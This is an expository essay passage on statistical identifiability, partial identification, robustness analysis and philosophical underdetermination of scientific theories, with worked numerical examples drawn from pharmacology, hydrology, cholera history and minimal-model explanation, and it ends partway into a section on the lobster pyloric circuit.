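*Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* (2013) shows that the best points to measure are where the best-fitting version of the rival curve has its largest errors. The exponential closest to $1/(1+t)$ has a $b$ of about 0.53. This curve is too high by 0.10 at $t=0.6$ and too low by 0.10 at $t=6.3$. The best design takes a third of the readings at the earlier time and two-thirds at the later one. With two early readings and four late ones, even the best-fitting exponential has a combined misfit of about 2.5 standard errors. When the rate was known, the best time was $t=2.5$, which is not close to either of these times.

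If $T$ is zero for every possible design, the rival can imitate the assumed curve perfectly, and only another kind of observation will help.

*Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) points out that the best design can depend sensitively on the parameter values assumed for the supposedly true model. If the true curve is $1/(1+10t)$, which falls ten times as fast, both models are nearly at zero by $t=6.3$, and the same six readings give a misfit of only about 0.3 standard errors. An experimenter can look for a design that works tolerably well over a range of parameter values, or average the criterion over a prior, as in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014). Another option is to take a few readings, refit both models and then choose the next times.

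### What the data still leave free

A profile likelihood shows how firmly the existing data hold a parameter. The modeller fixes the parameter at one value, refits all the others, records the quality of the best fit, and repeats this for a range of values. Andreas Raue and colleagues showed in 2009 how to use these profiles to detect both structural and practical non-identifiability. For normally distributed errors, the profile of a parameter $\theta_i$ is

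$$\chi^2_{PL}(\theta_i)=\min_{\theta_j,\;j\neq i}\chi^2(\theta),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the sum of squared misfits, each divided by the variance of the noise. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval contains every value whose profile is within 3.84 of the minimum.

For the three readings of the parcel, which averaged 1,000 grams, the profile of the weight $a$ is flat because a change in the zero error can offset any change in $a$. If we had held the zero error at 0 instead of refitting it, we would have got an interval of about 6 grams either side of 1,000, even though the readings alone don't constrain the parcel's weight.

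Refitting is therefore essential. *Parameter identifiability and uncertainty quantification in a delayed within-host HIV dynamical model* does this for a seven-parameter model, using simulated measurements of the amount of virus alone. For each fixed value of the infection rate, it refits the other six parameters so that they can compensate for the change.

Profiles can also be flat on one side only. In the enzyme reaction with rate $kAB/(K+A)$, the data may give a lower limit for $K$ but no upper limit. *Akt phosphorylates insulin receptor substrate to limit PI3K-mediated PIP3 synthesis*, a study of cell signalling, counts a parameter as identifiable only if its confidence interval is finite. But a finite interval may still be too wide to be useful, and *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* acknowledges that there is no sharp cutoff for how shallow a profile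 must be before the parameter counts as unidentifiable.

A flat profile can also suggest the next experiment. The modeller takes the refitted models from different points along it and compares their predictions for things nobody has measured. For the parcel, these models disagree about what the empty scale will show. If three empty readings average 10 grams, the profile becomes

$$\chi^2_{PL}(a)=0.06\,(a-990)^2+\text{constant},$$

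and the interval runs from 982 to 998 grams.

This interval depends on the model having the right form. If the scale also registers only 97 per cent of every load, the parcel weighs about 1,021 grams. The profile would not show this error, because it compares parameter values only within the chosen model.

### Reporting a range

Sometimes no feasible measurement will distinguish the remaining mechanisms. The quantity of interest may then be partially identified, meaning that the data and assumptions confine it to a range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) contrasts partial identification with the older view that researchers could learn a quantity either exactly or not at all.

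Suppose a clinic loses touch with 30 per cent of its patients, and 60 per cent of the rest have recovered. If $q$ is the unknown recovery rate among the missing patients, the overall rate is

$$0.7\times 0.6+0.3\times q.$$

Since $q$ must lie between 0 and 1, the overall rate lies between 0.42 and 0.72. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that the width of such a range equals the share of missing outcomes. Enrolling more patients won't narrow the range if the clinic still loses 30 per cent of them, but tracing the missing patients will. If staff trace half of them and find that 40 per cent of those traced have recovered, the range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.63.

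Assumptions can narrow the range too. If the missing patients recovered as often as the others, the rate is exactly 0.60. If we assume only that they recovered no more often than the others, the rate is between 0.42 and 0.60. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility". Reporting all three results lets readers see how much each assumption narrows the range.

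Combining several ranges can give a much narrower one. In Manski's example, records from three clinicians put the survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients all have the same chance of survival, it must lie in all three ranges, and therefore between 0.5 and 0.6. The second and third ranges set these limits, so the first adds nothing, even though it is the narrowest. If the three ranges had no value in common, the assumption of equal chances would have to be false.

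Ranges are often disappointingly wide when we ask whether a treatment works. Suppose half of a group chose to take a drug and 80 per cent of them recovered, compared with 40 per cent of the other half. We don't know how either half would have fared with the other choice. The recovery rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 if everyone took the drug, and from 0.2 to 0.7 if nobody did. The drug could therefore raise the rate by up to 70 percentage points or lower it by up to 30.

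*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such ranges often include zero effect, and that the method gives no limits if the outcomes are unbounded. The statistician William Cochran tried a similar approach for surveys with missing answers but abandoned it because the results were often too conservative. Wide ranges are a good reason to look for better data or defensible assumptions, but they don't make an unsupported point estimate more credible.

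### Choosing without a single best model

A health service, for example, may still be able to decide whether to give this drug to everyone. One rule, called maximin, is to choose the option with the better worst case. The drug's worst case is a recovery rate of 0.4 and the alternative's is 0.2, so the service would choose the drug under this rule.

Minimax regret instead compares the most that each choice could fall short of the best available choice, and selects the one with the smallest such shortfall. Giving the drug could lower the recovery rate by at most $0.7-0.4=0.3$, and withholding it could lower the rate by at most $0.9-0.2=0.7$, so this rule also favours the drug. The two rules can lead to different choices if, for example, the recovery rate without the drug is known to be 0.5. Maximin then favours withholding the drug, because the worst case with it is 0.4. Minimax regret still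 favours giving it, because giving it could lower the rate by at most 0.1, while withholding it could lower the rate by as much as 0.4.

If the service can divide patients between the options, it should give the drug to 70 per cent of them under Manski's formula for minimax regret, which reduces the greatest possible loss from 0.3 to 0.21. If the service also assigns patients at random, it will learn which option works better.

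Hydrologists face the same problem with models of rivers. Beven calls it equifinality, a term he took from the study of landforms, where different processes and histories can produce similar hills or valleys. In river models, many parameter sets, and often several model structures, fit the measured flow acceptably. Beven argues that modellers should keep all the acceptable models instead of searching for one optimum, which may change when the calibration data change.

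Beven and Andrew Binley introduced a method for this in 1992 called Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation, or GLUE. The modeller runs the model with many randomly chosen parameter sets, scores how well each matches the records, and drops those that score below a chosen threshold. The remaining sets contribute to the forecast in proportion to their scores.

Statisticians have criticized GLUE because the modeller may choose the score subjectively, without a formal model of the errors. The weights are therefore not true probabilities, and a 90 per cent range need not contain 90 per cent of future flows. Beven replies that formal methods usually assume the model's structure is correct and treat its errors as measurement errors, although faulty rainfall data and a simplified description of the catchment often cause much larger errors.

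Suppose two models have typical errors of 1.00 and 1.05 units over 1,000 flow readings. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and we estimate their size separately for each model, the likelihoods favour the first model by a factor of about $10^{21}$. A score based on the reciprocal of the error variance favours it by a factor of only 1.1. The first factor is hard to believe if both models are simplifications, and errors in successive flow readings are usually correlated. But the second is no better justified as a ratio of probabilities. GLUE can also use formal likelihoods where their assumptions are reasonable. Otherwise, it is safer to treat the surviving models as a set of possibilities than to give them precise odds.

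We can then check whether the acceptable models lead to different decisions. If they all predict that the highest flood of the century will be between 2.1 and 2.7 metres, a town considering a 3-metre wall does not need to find out which model is right. If the predictions range from 2.4 to 3.6 metres, the wall would be high enough under some models but not others, so the town has a reason to pay for measurements that distinguish the models with high forecasts from those with low ones.

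Climate scientists face a similar problem because several dozen groups run their own models and past data do not single out a best one. Manski and colleagues have applied minimax regret across such models to weigh the cost of reducing emissions against the damage from warming. But these rules cover only the listed possibilities, so they offer no protection if the correct model is one nobody has thought of.

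### Does agreement between models make a result credible?

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify other things differently. If the models all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications.

One example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to use a wider range of conditions. Levins derived it from a model with two habitats, from another with a continuous range of environments, and from a third that followed a single gene. By contrast, the claim that species with a high growth rate $r$ have smaller average populations was fragile. It follows from a standard growth equation, but adding predators that remove a fixed proportion $p$ of the population can reverse it. In a constant environment that can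 support $K$ individuals, the population then settles at

$$K\left(1-\frac{p}{r}\right).$$

With $K=1{,}000$ and $p=0.1$, raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the population from 500 to 800.

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. If we know that at least one of the models is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But if all the models are false, or we don't know whether any is true, their agreement doesn't guarantee that the result is true, because they may share a mistake.

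Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, accepted this logic for arbitrary sets of models but argued that robustness supports a more limited conclusion. The example is a model of prey $V$ and predators $P$:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=rV-aVP,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=baVP-mP.$$

$r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, $a$ is the rate of capture, and $b$ is the number of new predators per captured prey. The average populations are $m/(ab)$ prey and $r/a$ predators. With $r=1$, $m=0.5$, $a=0.01$ and $b=0.1$, there are on average 500 prey and 100 predators. If a pesticide harms both species, lowering $r$ to 0.8 and raising $m$ to 0.7, the average number of prey rises to 700 and the average number of predators falls to 80.

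Weisberg then added a limit on how many prey the environment can support. This removes the endless cycles that the original model predicts, but the pesticide still helps the prey. If the limit is 2,000, the prey again increase from 500 to 700, while the predators fall from 75 to 52. The pesticide also helps the prey if there is a limit to how much each predator can eat.

Weisberg calls the result a robust theorem. If predator numbers depend mostly on the growth of the prey, and prey numbers mostly on the death rate of the predators, then a general pesticide will favour the prey, other things being equal. Comparing models helps us find this claim and the conditions under which it fails. Our confidence that it applies to real animals comes from what Weisberg calls low-level confirmation, which is earlier evidence that such equations can represent populations. To predict what will happen in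 a particular field, a biologist still has to check that the condition holds there and that nothing else interferes.

Weisberg answers the objection by giving up the stronger claim that agreement itself confirms a prediction. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why that claim is tempting. If scales from several manufacturers show the same weight, the best explanation is the weight itself, because it causes all the readings. But a predator population does not cause a result to appear in a model's equations, so the truth of the result does not explain the agreement between models in the same way.

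McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that learning what follows from a model can't change the probability of anything, because a valid derivation is a logical truth. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers don't know all the consequences of their assumptions in advance. When they find that a result doesn't depend on a doubtful assumption, they have reason to think that the shared core is responsible for it. This finding isn't empirical support by itself, but it becomes indirect support if the same core also accounts for a different result that observations have confirmed.

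How strongly agreement among models supports a conclusion therefore depends on how the investigator obtained the models. Ten variants built around the same untested assumption may all be wrong. But suppose ten quite different models remain after comparison with the data, and together they hold 95 per cent of the posterior probability. If all ten imply that a species is declining, the probability of a decline is at least 95 per cent, even if no single model has a probability above 10 per cent.

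## Does underdetermination undermine belief in successful theories?

Blood readings that can't separate the work of the kidneys from that of the liver leave one gap in a doctor's knowledge. Some philosophers draw a much wider conclusion from underdetermination, arguing that if every theory has rivals that fit equally well, nobody has good reason to believe in the atoms or gravitational fields that successful theories describe.

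This argument draws on two problems, which the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls holist and contrastive underdetermination in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails and scientists know that some assumption was wrong but not which one. Contrastive underdetermination can arise even when every prediction succeeds, because another theory might have done just as well.

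### Which assumption was wrong?

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit astronomers had calculated for it. Their calculation used Newton's laws, but it also assumed there were only seven planets. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the laws and worked out where an eighth planet would have to be, and in 1846 this led to the discovery of Neptune. Mercury also deviated slightly from its predicted orbit, and in 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

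Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. A prediction follows only from a group of hypotheses, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is false but not which one. For example, Léon Foucault's apparatus showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory predicted and contrary to the particle theory. Duhem thought that determined physicists could still have built a particle theory that agreed with this result. He relied on scientists' "good sense" to judge when to stop making such repairs, but admitted that good sense is vague and that people differ in how much they have.

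Probabilities can help decide which assumption to blame for a failed prediction, a judgement Duhem left to good sense. Suppose astronomers give Newton's laws a probability of 0.95 and think an undiscovered planet is as likely as not. The deviation in the orbit is impossible if the laws are true and there is no such planet, and equally probable in the other three cases. After the deviation appears, the probability of the laws falls only to 0.90, while that of a hidden planet rises to 0.95. But if astronomers then find nothing in a search that had a 99 per cent chance of detecting any such planet, the probability of the laws drops to 0.16, so the laws are probably at fault rather than the assumption that there is no hidden planet.

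A failed prediction can even count in favour of each hypothesis that went into it. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) credits this observation to Wesley Salmon. Suppose there is a probability of 0.1 that two hypotheses are both true, 0.2 that only the first is, 0.2 that only the second is, and 0.5 that neither is. If both are true, a particular result cannot occur. If exactly one is true, the result is certain, and if neither is, it has a probability of 0.2. When the result occurs, it shows that the hypotheses are not both true, but it raises the probability of each from 0.3 to 0.4. Evidence can therefore bear on individual hypotheses even though scientists test them in groups.

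W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge. In 1951 he described our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at the edges. If we see no brick houses on Elm Street, we can give up the belief that there are some, or decide that we are on another street or are hallucinating. Quine wrote that we can hold any statement true "come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he later reduced the unit of testing from the whole of science to what he called a "critical semantic mass" of claims.

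In *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), Laudan replied that people can keep any belief, but that this matters for science only if doing so is always reasonable, which Quine had not shown. Laudan agreed that many theories can imply the same evidence, but denied that the evidence must therefore support them all equally. Evidence can also be inconclusive and still rule out a great deal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone spends \$10 on apples at \$1 and oranges at \$2, and buys some of each. Four combinations are possible, but none includes six oranges. Some sociologists infer from underdetermination that evidence hardly constrains what scientists believe. That inference requires every rival theory to have equal support, and Laudan found no good argument that it does.

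Quine could answer that the rules of good reasoning are also part of the web of belief, so someone who revised them too might find very strange beliefs reasonable. This makes it hard to say from a neutral standpoint which web is better. But it gives an astronomer no reason to change the rules now, and anyone who argues for a change must rely on some rules to do so.

### Rivals that no observation can separate

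Newton's mechanics provides the standard example of contrastive underdetermination. Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at absolute rest. Suppose instead that it drifts at a constant velocity $v$, so that the position $x_i$ of each body becomes $x_i+vt$. The distances between bodies stay the same, and so do the gravitational forces $F_i$, which depend on those distances. The accelerations don't change either:

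$$m_i\frac{d^2}{dt^2}(x_i+vt)=m_i\frac{d^2x_i}{dt^2}=F_i.$$

A universe at rest and one drifting at 100 kilometres a second would therefore look identical to anyone inside them. In modelling terms, $v$ is structurally unidentifiable.

In the 2025 book *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, Tulodziecki sets out the general argument against belief in successful theories. The first premise is that every theory has incompatible rivals with the same observable consequences, and the second is that only those consequences bear on which theory to believe. If both premises are true, we never have a reason to believe one theory rather than its rivals.

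Bas van Fraassen, who made the Newtonian example famous in 1980, holds that science has only ever aimed for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable, whether or not they are true. Equivalent rivals don't threaten that aim, because if one of them is adequate, they all are. Many readers think he used the example to show that scientists must lower their ambitions, but this is a misreading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

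Critics objected that we can't be sure of a theory's future predictions either. Van Fraassen accepts this risk because he thinks it is the smallest we can take while still making full use of a theory. It is never greater than the risk of believing the theory is true, since a true theory's predictions are all correct. If two incompatible theories make the same predictions and each has a probability of 0.4, those predictions are correct with a probability of at least 0.8. Most philosophers still see no reason to believe as little as possible rather than as much as the evidence supports.

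### Does equal fit mean equal support?

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises in 1991. They argued that equivalence is relative to the state of science, including its background theories, so the first premise is in doubt. Defenders of the underdetermination argument reply that a theory need not have the same equivalent rival at all times, as long as it always has one. They also point out that we can compare whole systems of belief, background theories included.

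Laudan and Leplin disputed the second premise, arguing that theories can have the same consequences but different support. If coffee cures colds, a cold should clear up after several days of drinking coffee, but a recovery hardly supports the hypothesis because colds clear up anyway. Evidence can also support a theory indirectly. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, supported statistical mechanics and, through it, the atomic theory.

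Tulodziecki reports Samir Okasha's objection that this reasoning relies on incompatible principles. If evidence supported every theory that implies it, and also everything else that such a theory implies, it would support any claim. For example, the jittering would support the theory that grains jitter and that the Moon is made of cheese, and hence the claim about the Moon. We can avoid this by working out the probability of each claim separately, but then two rivals that give all the evidence the same probability keep their prior odds.

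Norton discusses a rival to geology in which the world began in 4004 BC with fossils already in place. He denies that the fossil record supports both accounts equally, since nothing in it favors 4004 BC over last Tuesday. But he accepts that in Bayesian reasoning only prior probabilities can separate such rivals. The arbitrary date would give this one a low prior. If all such stories together had a probability of 1 in 1,000, spread evenly over 6,000 possible years, the 4004 BC version would have a prior of 1 in 6 million.

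Many supposed rivals differ in their observable consequences. In *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, Worrall (2011) distinguishes theories that fit the same existing data from theories that agree on everything observable. Duhem showed that scientists can always repair a theory to fit the existing data, but Worrall sees no reason to think those data support the repaired theory as well as they support its rival.

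### One theory in two notations?

Two theories that agree about all possible observations may be the same theory written in two ways. Norton argues that a short proof of their observational equivalence is a reason to suspect this. To give such a proof, we have to describe the theories' observable consequences, and normally we can do so only by using the theories' own concepts. A proof short enough for a journal article is therefore likely to succeed only if the two theories have very similar structures. If one theory contains something extra, the observations don't require it, and it may correspond to nothing in nature.

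Newton's absolute velocity is one such extra, and the ether in Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electricity and light is another. No experiment can detect the ether's state of rest, and Einstein's special theory of relativity makes the same predictions without an ether. Most physicists gave up the ether, but Lorentz went on believing in it, and Norton accepts that nothing forced him to stop. But he argues that doubtful pairs like these are poor evidence that every theory has a genuine rival.

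Removing the extra part may not always leave a theory. There is also no agreed test of when two theories are the same. Quine proposed that two theories are the same if reinterpreting the terms of one turns it into the other, as when someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics. Magnus, in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, argues that this test gives the wrong answer in important cases.

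Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, contrast Norton's argument with one from Laudan and Leplin. The two arguments can't both apply to the same pair of theories, because the evidence must support two versions of one theory equally.

Norton's argument also does not carry over to models that are equivalent only for a limited kind of observation. One line of algebra shows that blood readings can't distinguish removal by the kidneys from removal by the liver, but these are different processes. Two histories of a group of birds also describe different events if many species died out in one and none in the other.

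### Theories that nobody has thought of

The convincing examples of fully equivalent theories all come from highly mathematical physics. Philip Kitcher and others therefore ask sceptics to produce a serious rival before anyone gives up a theory. Sceptics can construct a rival to any theory, for example by asserting that everything observable happens as if the theory were true, but that the theory is false. Kyle Stanford compares such rivals to Descartes's deceiving demon, since they cast the same doubt on all knowledge and raise no special problem for science.

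Stanford's own argument needs only a theory that nobody has proposed and that fits today's evidence well. That theory need not be equivalent to the accepted one, so later evidence could distinguish the two. He argues that scientists have repeatedly missed such theories. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported the later mechanics of Descartes, Newton and Einstein, which Aristotle's followers had never thought of. Stanford infers that scientists today are probably missing serious alternatives too.

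How much this should lower our confidence depends on how much probability we reserve for theories that nobody has proposed, and on how many of them we expect to fit new evidence. Stanford's history bears on both. Suppose that a leading theory and its only known rival each have a prior of 0.35, which leaves 0.30 for unproposed theories. New evidence then rules out the known rival. If theories holding a third of that 0.30 also predict the new evidence, the probability of the leading theory rises to 0.78. If all of them do, it rises only to 0.54.

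One objection is that the past may be a poor guide to how often scientists overlook alternatives today. Far more people work in science now, with better instruments and mathematics, so they may overlook fewer. The record also varies between fields. Physicists have replaced their theories of mechanics more than once, but biologists have accepted since the seventeenth century that blood circulates.

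A new theory may also preserve much of the old one. Engineers still use Newton's equations for most spacecraft, because Einstein's give almost the same results at low speeds and in weak gravity. This doesn't show that Newton was right about what gravity is. Stanford concedes that history provides only fallible evidence.

### Can theoretical virtues break a tie?

Philosophers who defend belief in successful theories often argue that a theory is more likely to be true if, besides fitting the data, it has theoretical virtues such as simplicity, explanatory power and success in predicting new phenomena. Tulodziecki tests this idea on a nineteenth-century dispute about the cause of cholera. Most experts blamed miasmas, airborne poisons from decaying matter, but the London physician John Snow blamed water contaminated by the excreta of the sick.

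Snow could explain why cholera was common among miners, who ate underground with unwashed hands, and rare among workers at a brewery in the middle of an outbreak, who drank beer and had a separate well. The miasma theory explained why cholera was worst in hot weather and crowded places, and why quarantines didn't stop it. It also led William Farr, a government statistician, to a formula for how cholera deaths fell with elevation, which matched the records very closely.

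Tulodziecki argues that we should expect both sides to have such virtues, because a theory without them would not become a serious competitor. There is no agreed way to weigh one virtue against another, and how well a theory explains something depends partly on what its competitors can explain. The miasma theory had such virtues and still turned out to be false. One such case doesn't rule out that true theories have these virtues more often than false ones, but it does show that we can't rely on the virtues to settle a close contest.

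Tulodziecki concludes that virtues can sometimes help, but only when they contribute to something scientists are trying to achieve. The claim that fairies cause cholera is simple, but it would not have helped anyone studying the disease.

Low ground tended to have bad water as well as bad air, so Farr's formula did not distinguish between the theories. Snow found a better comparison in a district of South London where two companies supplied 300,000 people living side by side with water. One took its water from a polluted part of the Thames and the other from further upstream. Neighbours breathed the same air, but those who drank the polluted water were more likely to die of cholera. Even so, experts accepted Snow's view only gradually. Farr himself helped gather some of the later evidence during the epidemic of 1866.

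### Believing only in structure

Structural realists believe in the relations that a successful theory's equations describe, but not in what the theory tells us about the nature of the things related. The view goes back to Henri Poincaré, and Worrall revived it in 1989. In the 1820s, for example, Augustin Fresnel derived equations for reflected light by treating light as vibrations in an elastic ether. For light that strikes a surface head-on, the reflected fraction is

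$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the refractive index. For glass with an index of 1.5, this is 4 per cent. James Clerk Maxwell's theory describes light as a wave of electric and magnetic fields instead, but it leads to the same equations. A structural realist would have believed Fresnel's equations without believing his account of the ether.

Structure doesn't always survive a change of theory. Tulodziecki found that the germ theory of disease kept none of the miasma theory's laws, mechanisms or structure, and Farr's formula eventually failed.

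Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, raises a different problem, which is that a theory can't be more probable than anything it implies. If Fresnel's theory implies an elastic ether, and the evidence gives that ether a probability of 0.3, the theory's probability can't exceed 0.3, however many of its predictions succeed. Boge argues that the parts of a general theory gain support only through the whole. Structural realists would then have to treat an equation's survival from one theory to the next as evidence in its own right, which is controversial. But simple models show that this holism isn't universal, since readings from a scale support a claim about $a+b$ without supporting any claim about how the total divides between $a$ and $b$.

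Like structural realism, Frank's emphasis on symmetries limits what a success supports to something that rival accounts share. Frank cites the philosophical literature and suggests that symmetries offer "a way forward", since we can use them to identify what kind of underdetermination we face. However, he is writing about a single pattern, and he expects scientists to then study the details that the pattern hides. Structural realists are concerned with all the evidence for a theory, and think that the nature of things may stay unknown.

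We also can't tell from a symmetry alone whether the quantity it changes is unreal or merely unmeasured. Adding the same velocity to everything in a Newtonian universe changes no possible observation, and most physicists conclude that absolute velocity doesn't exist. Shifting 10 grams from the parcel to the scale's zero error changes none of the readings either, but the parcel still has a definite weight.

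### What a pattern adds to belief

Is Frank right that symmetries are the only information a pattern reveals? The data $D$ leave the odds between equivalent models unchanged, so for a model $m$ in the equivalence class $C$,

$$P(m\mid D)=P(C\mid D)\,P(m\mid C).$$

Only the first factor, the probability of the class, depends on the data. So if the space of models is fixed and the pattern is all the data, Frank's claim is correct about what the pattern adds.

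How strongly we should believe a model also depends on the second factor. Suppose the heights of some plants follow a bell curve, and this raises the probability that height is the sum of many small influences from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose also that, if height is such a sum, earlier breeding experiments give a probability of 0.8 that most of the influences are genetic. The probability of the genetic model then rises from 0.40 to 0.72. The curve isn't evidence for genes over soil or weather, but someone who knows about the experiments still has good reason to believe the genetic explanation.

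The calculation assumes that the right model is on the list. If the data leave a one in five chance that it isn't, the probability of the genetic model is only 0.58. Adding a missing model can also change the symmetries. Once we allow for a stiff spring in the scale, for example, the readings no longer determine even $a+b$. The symmetries that Frank regards as the only information in a pattern therefore depend partly on which models people have thought of.

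## Does a good explanation need the true mechanism?

If a bell curve appears whatever the details of the process behind it, describing those details correctly may add little to an explanation of the curve. Some philosophers of science go further and hold that a model can explain a pattern even if it misdescribes almost everything in the system that produced it. Others reply that a model without the mechanism only describes the pattern, however well it fits. Experiments on a few nerve cells in crabs and lobsters suggest that whether an explanation needs the mechanism depends on whether we want to explain the pattern itself or how a particular animal produces it.

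### Explaining with a caricature

In 2014 the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued that scientists often explain with minimal models, which are caricatures that keep only the features needed to produce a pattern. Their main example is a lattice gas, a computer model in which identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide under simple rules. No liquid works like this, but when we average over many particles, the gas flows through a channel as a real liquid does, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

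A short calculation shows why this profile is so widespread. In a steady flow, pressure pushes each layer of liquid forward with a force $f$ per unit of volume, and friction with the neighbouring layers holds it back. Let $u(y)$ be the speed at a distance $y$ from one wall, $h$ the width of the channel and $\eta$ the viscosity. If the liquid touching the walls is at rest, the forces balance when

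$$\eta\,\frac{d^2u}{dy^2}=-f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{f}{2\eta}\,y\,(h-y).$$

The molecules affect the result only through $\eta$, which changes the speed but not the shape. Halfway between a wall and the middle, honey and water each move at three-quarters of their own top speed.

In *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, McKenna (2021) reports that Batterman and Rice name three features that the lattice gas shares with real fluids: its parts affect only their neighbours, it conserves quantities such as momentum, and it has the right symmetries. But they deny that these shared features alone make the model explanatory. In their view, it also needs a demonstration that the remaining differences don't matter. For fluids, they get that demonstration from the renormalization group, which places the lattice gas and real fluids in the same universality class.

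Their other example is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species produce about as many males as females. Every child has one father and one mother, so all the males of a generation together have as many children as all the females. If 40 sons and 60 daughters produce 120 children, each son has three on average and each daughter two. Parents who tend to have sons then leave more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the advantage disappears. If $N_m$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of sons and daughters, and $c_m$ and $c_f$ are what each costs to raise, this happens when

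$$N_m c_m=N_f c_f.$$

If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, the sexes are equally common. If a son takes twice as much as a daughter, there will be two daughters for every son. The equation doesn't include the species' diet or the genes that determine sex. In each species it applies to, though, giving up one son must always free the same amount of resources for daughters.

### Do the shared features do the explaining?

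Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objected that if belonging to the same class lets the lattice gas explain the flow of honey, it should also let honey explain the lattice gas. Yet scientists never explain a simple model by pointing to a messy real system. McKenna replies that neither explains the other. Instead, the pattern they share is explained by showing that their differences are irrelevant to it. This answers the objection, but it reduces the lattice gas to a striking example of how little the pattern requires, while the explanation comes from the mathematics.

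Lange also argued that belonging to the same universality class is itself a shared feature, so Batterman and Rice hold a version of the view they reject. McKenna grants that we can call it a shared feature, but points out that we can't tell from it how accurately a model must represent its target. The disagreement is partly about words. Fisher's case favours Lange, because the fixed rate of exchange is an ordinary fact about each species and a large part of the explanation.

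A more substantial dispute is whether an explanation must show why such different systems share the relevant features. Lange holds that an explanation of a flow by a symmetry can be complete without explaining the symmetry. McKenna answers that without the renormalization argument, the match between the lattice gas and a real fluid might be a coincidence, and we couldn't use the lattice gas to explain the fluid.

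That is a good reason to want the argument as evidence for the explanation, but it does not make the argument part of the explanation. An investigator who blames a fire on a short circuit needs evidence of the short circuit, but that evidence did not help start the fire. So Lange seems to be right about explaining a single flow. Batterman and Rice have a stronger case if we ask why honey, water and a lattice gas all have the same profile. A list of what the three share does not answer this unless we also know that their many differences do not affect the profile.

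### Causes that make a difference

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposed a way to decide which details belong in an explanation. We start with a full causal account of an event, then remove details or make them less specific as far as we can while the account still implies the event. Suppose a bridge that can carry 30 tonnes collapses under a blue lorry weighing 41.3 tonnes. We remove the colour and replace "41.3 tonnes" with "more than 30 tonnes". Strevens counts only the remaining causal factors as explanatory, because only they made a difference to whether the bridge fell.

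On this account, a false assumption in a model can be useful because it marks something that makes no difference. The lattice gas replaces a liquid's molecules with a hexagonal grid and still produces the right flow, so the shape of the molecules doesn't matter. Strevens therefore agrees with Batterman and Rice that less detail can make an explanation better, but he thinks the remaining causes are what explain the flow.

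Strevens adds that we may not remove detail from an explanation by lumping together causes of quite different kinds, as in "the bridge fell because of a heavy lorry or an earthquake". Otherwise, we could explain any pattern by listing every mechanism that might produce it. Under this rule, a pattern that several unrelated mechanisms can produce may need several explanations.

David Kaplan and Carl Craver set a stricter standard for neuroscience in 2011. In their view, a model explains only if at least some of its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the relations between those variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. The model may be incomplete or idealized, but it can't be only a formula that matches the data.

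One of their targets was a model of finger movements. People who wag their two index fingers alternately, and then speed up, suddenly switch to moving them in mirror image. If $\phi$ is the difference in phase between the fingers, the model is

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}=-a\sin\phi-2b\sin 2\phi.$$

Alternating movement corresponds to $\phi=\pi$, which is stable only while $b/a$ is above 1/4. If this ratio falls as the fingers speed up, the model correctly predicts the switch. But $a$ and $b$ don't stand for any known part of the brain or muscles. Kaplan and Craver concluded that the model summarizes the behaviour but doesn't explain it, any more than a falling barometer explains the storm it predicts. Someone who knew only the formula wouldn't know which nerve to treat if a patient's fingers failed to switch.

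Rice has since restated the opposing view in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*. He argues that modellers often want to explain a pattern across systems with very different causes and mechanisms, so searching for a common mechanism would not serve their purpose. The lattice gas can't settle this disagreement because Kaplan and Craver were writing about neuroscience, so a neural circuit whose parts researchers have mapped is a fairer test.

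### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The muscles of the pylorus, a region of the lobster's stomach, contract in a regular rhythm. A few neurons produce this rhythm by firing bursts in a fixed order. The pacemaker neurons, AB and PD, fire first and inhibit the others while firing. When the inhibition ends, the LP neuron recovers and fires, followed by the PY neurons.

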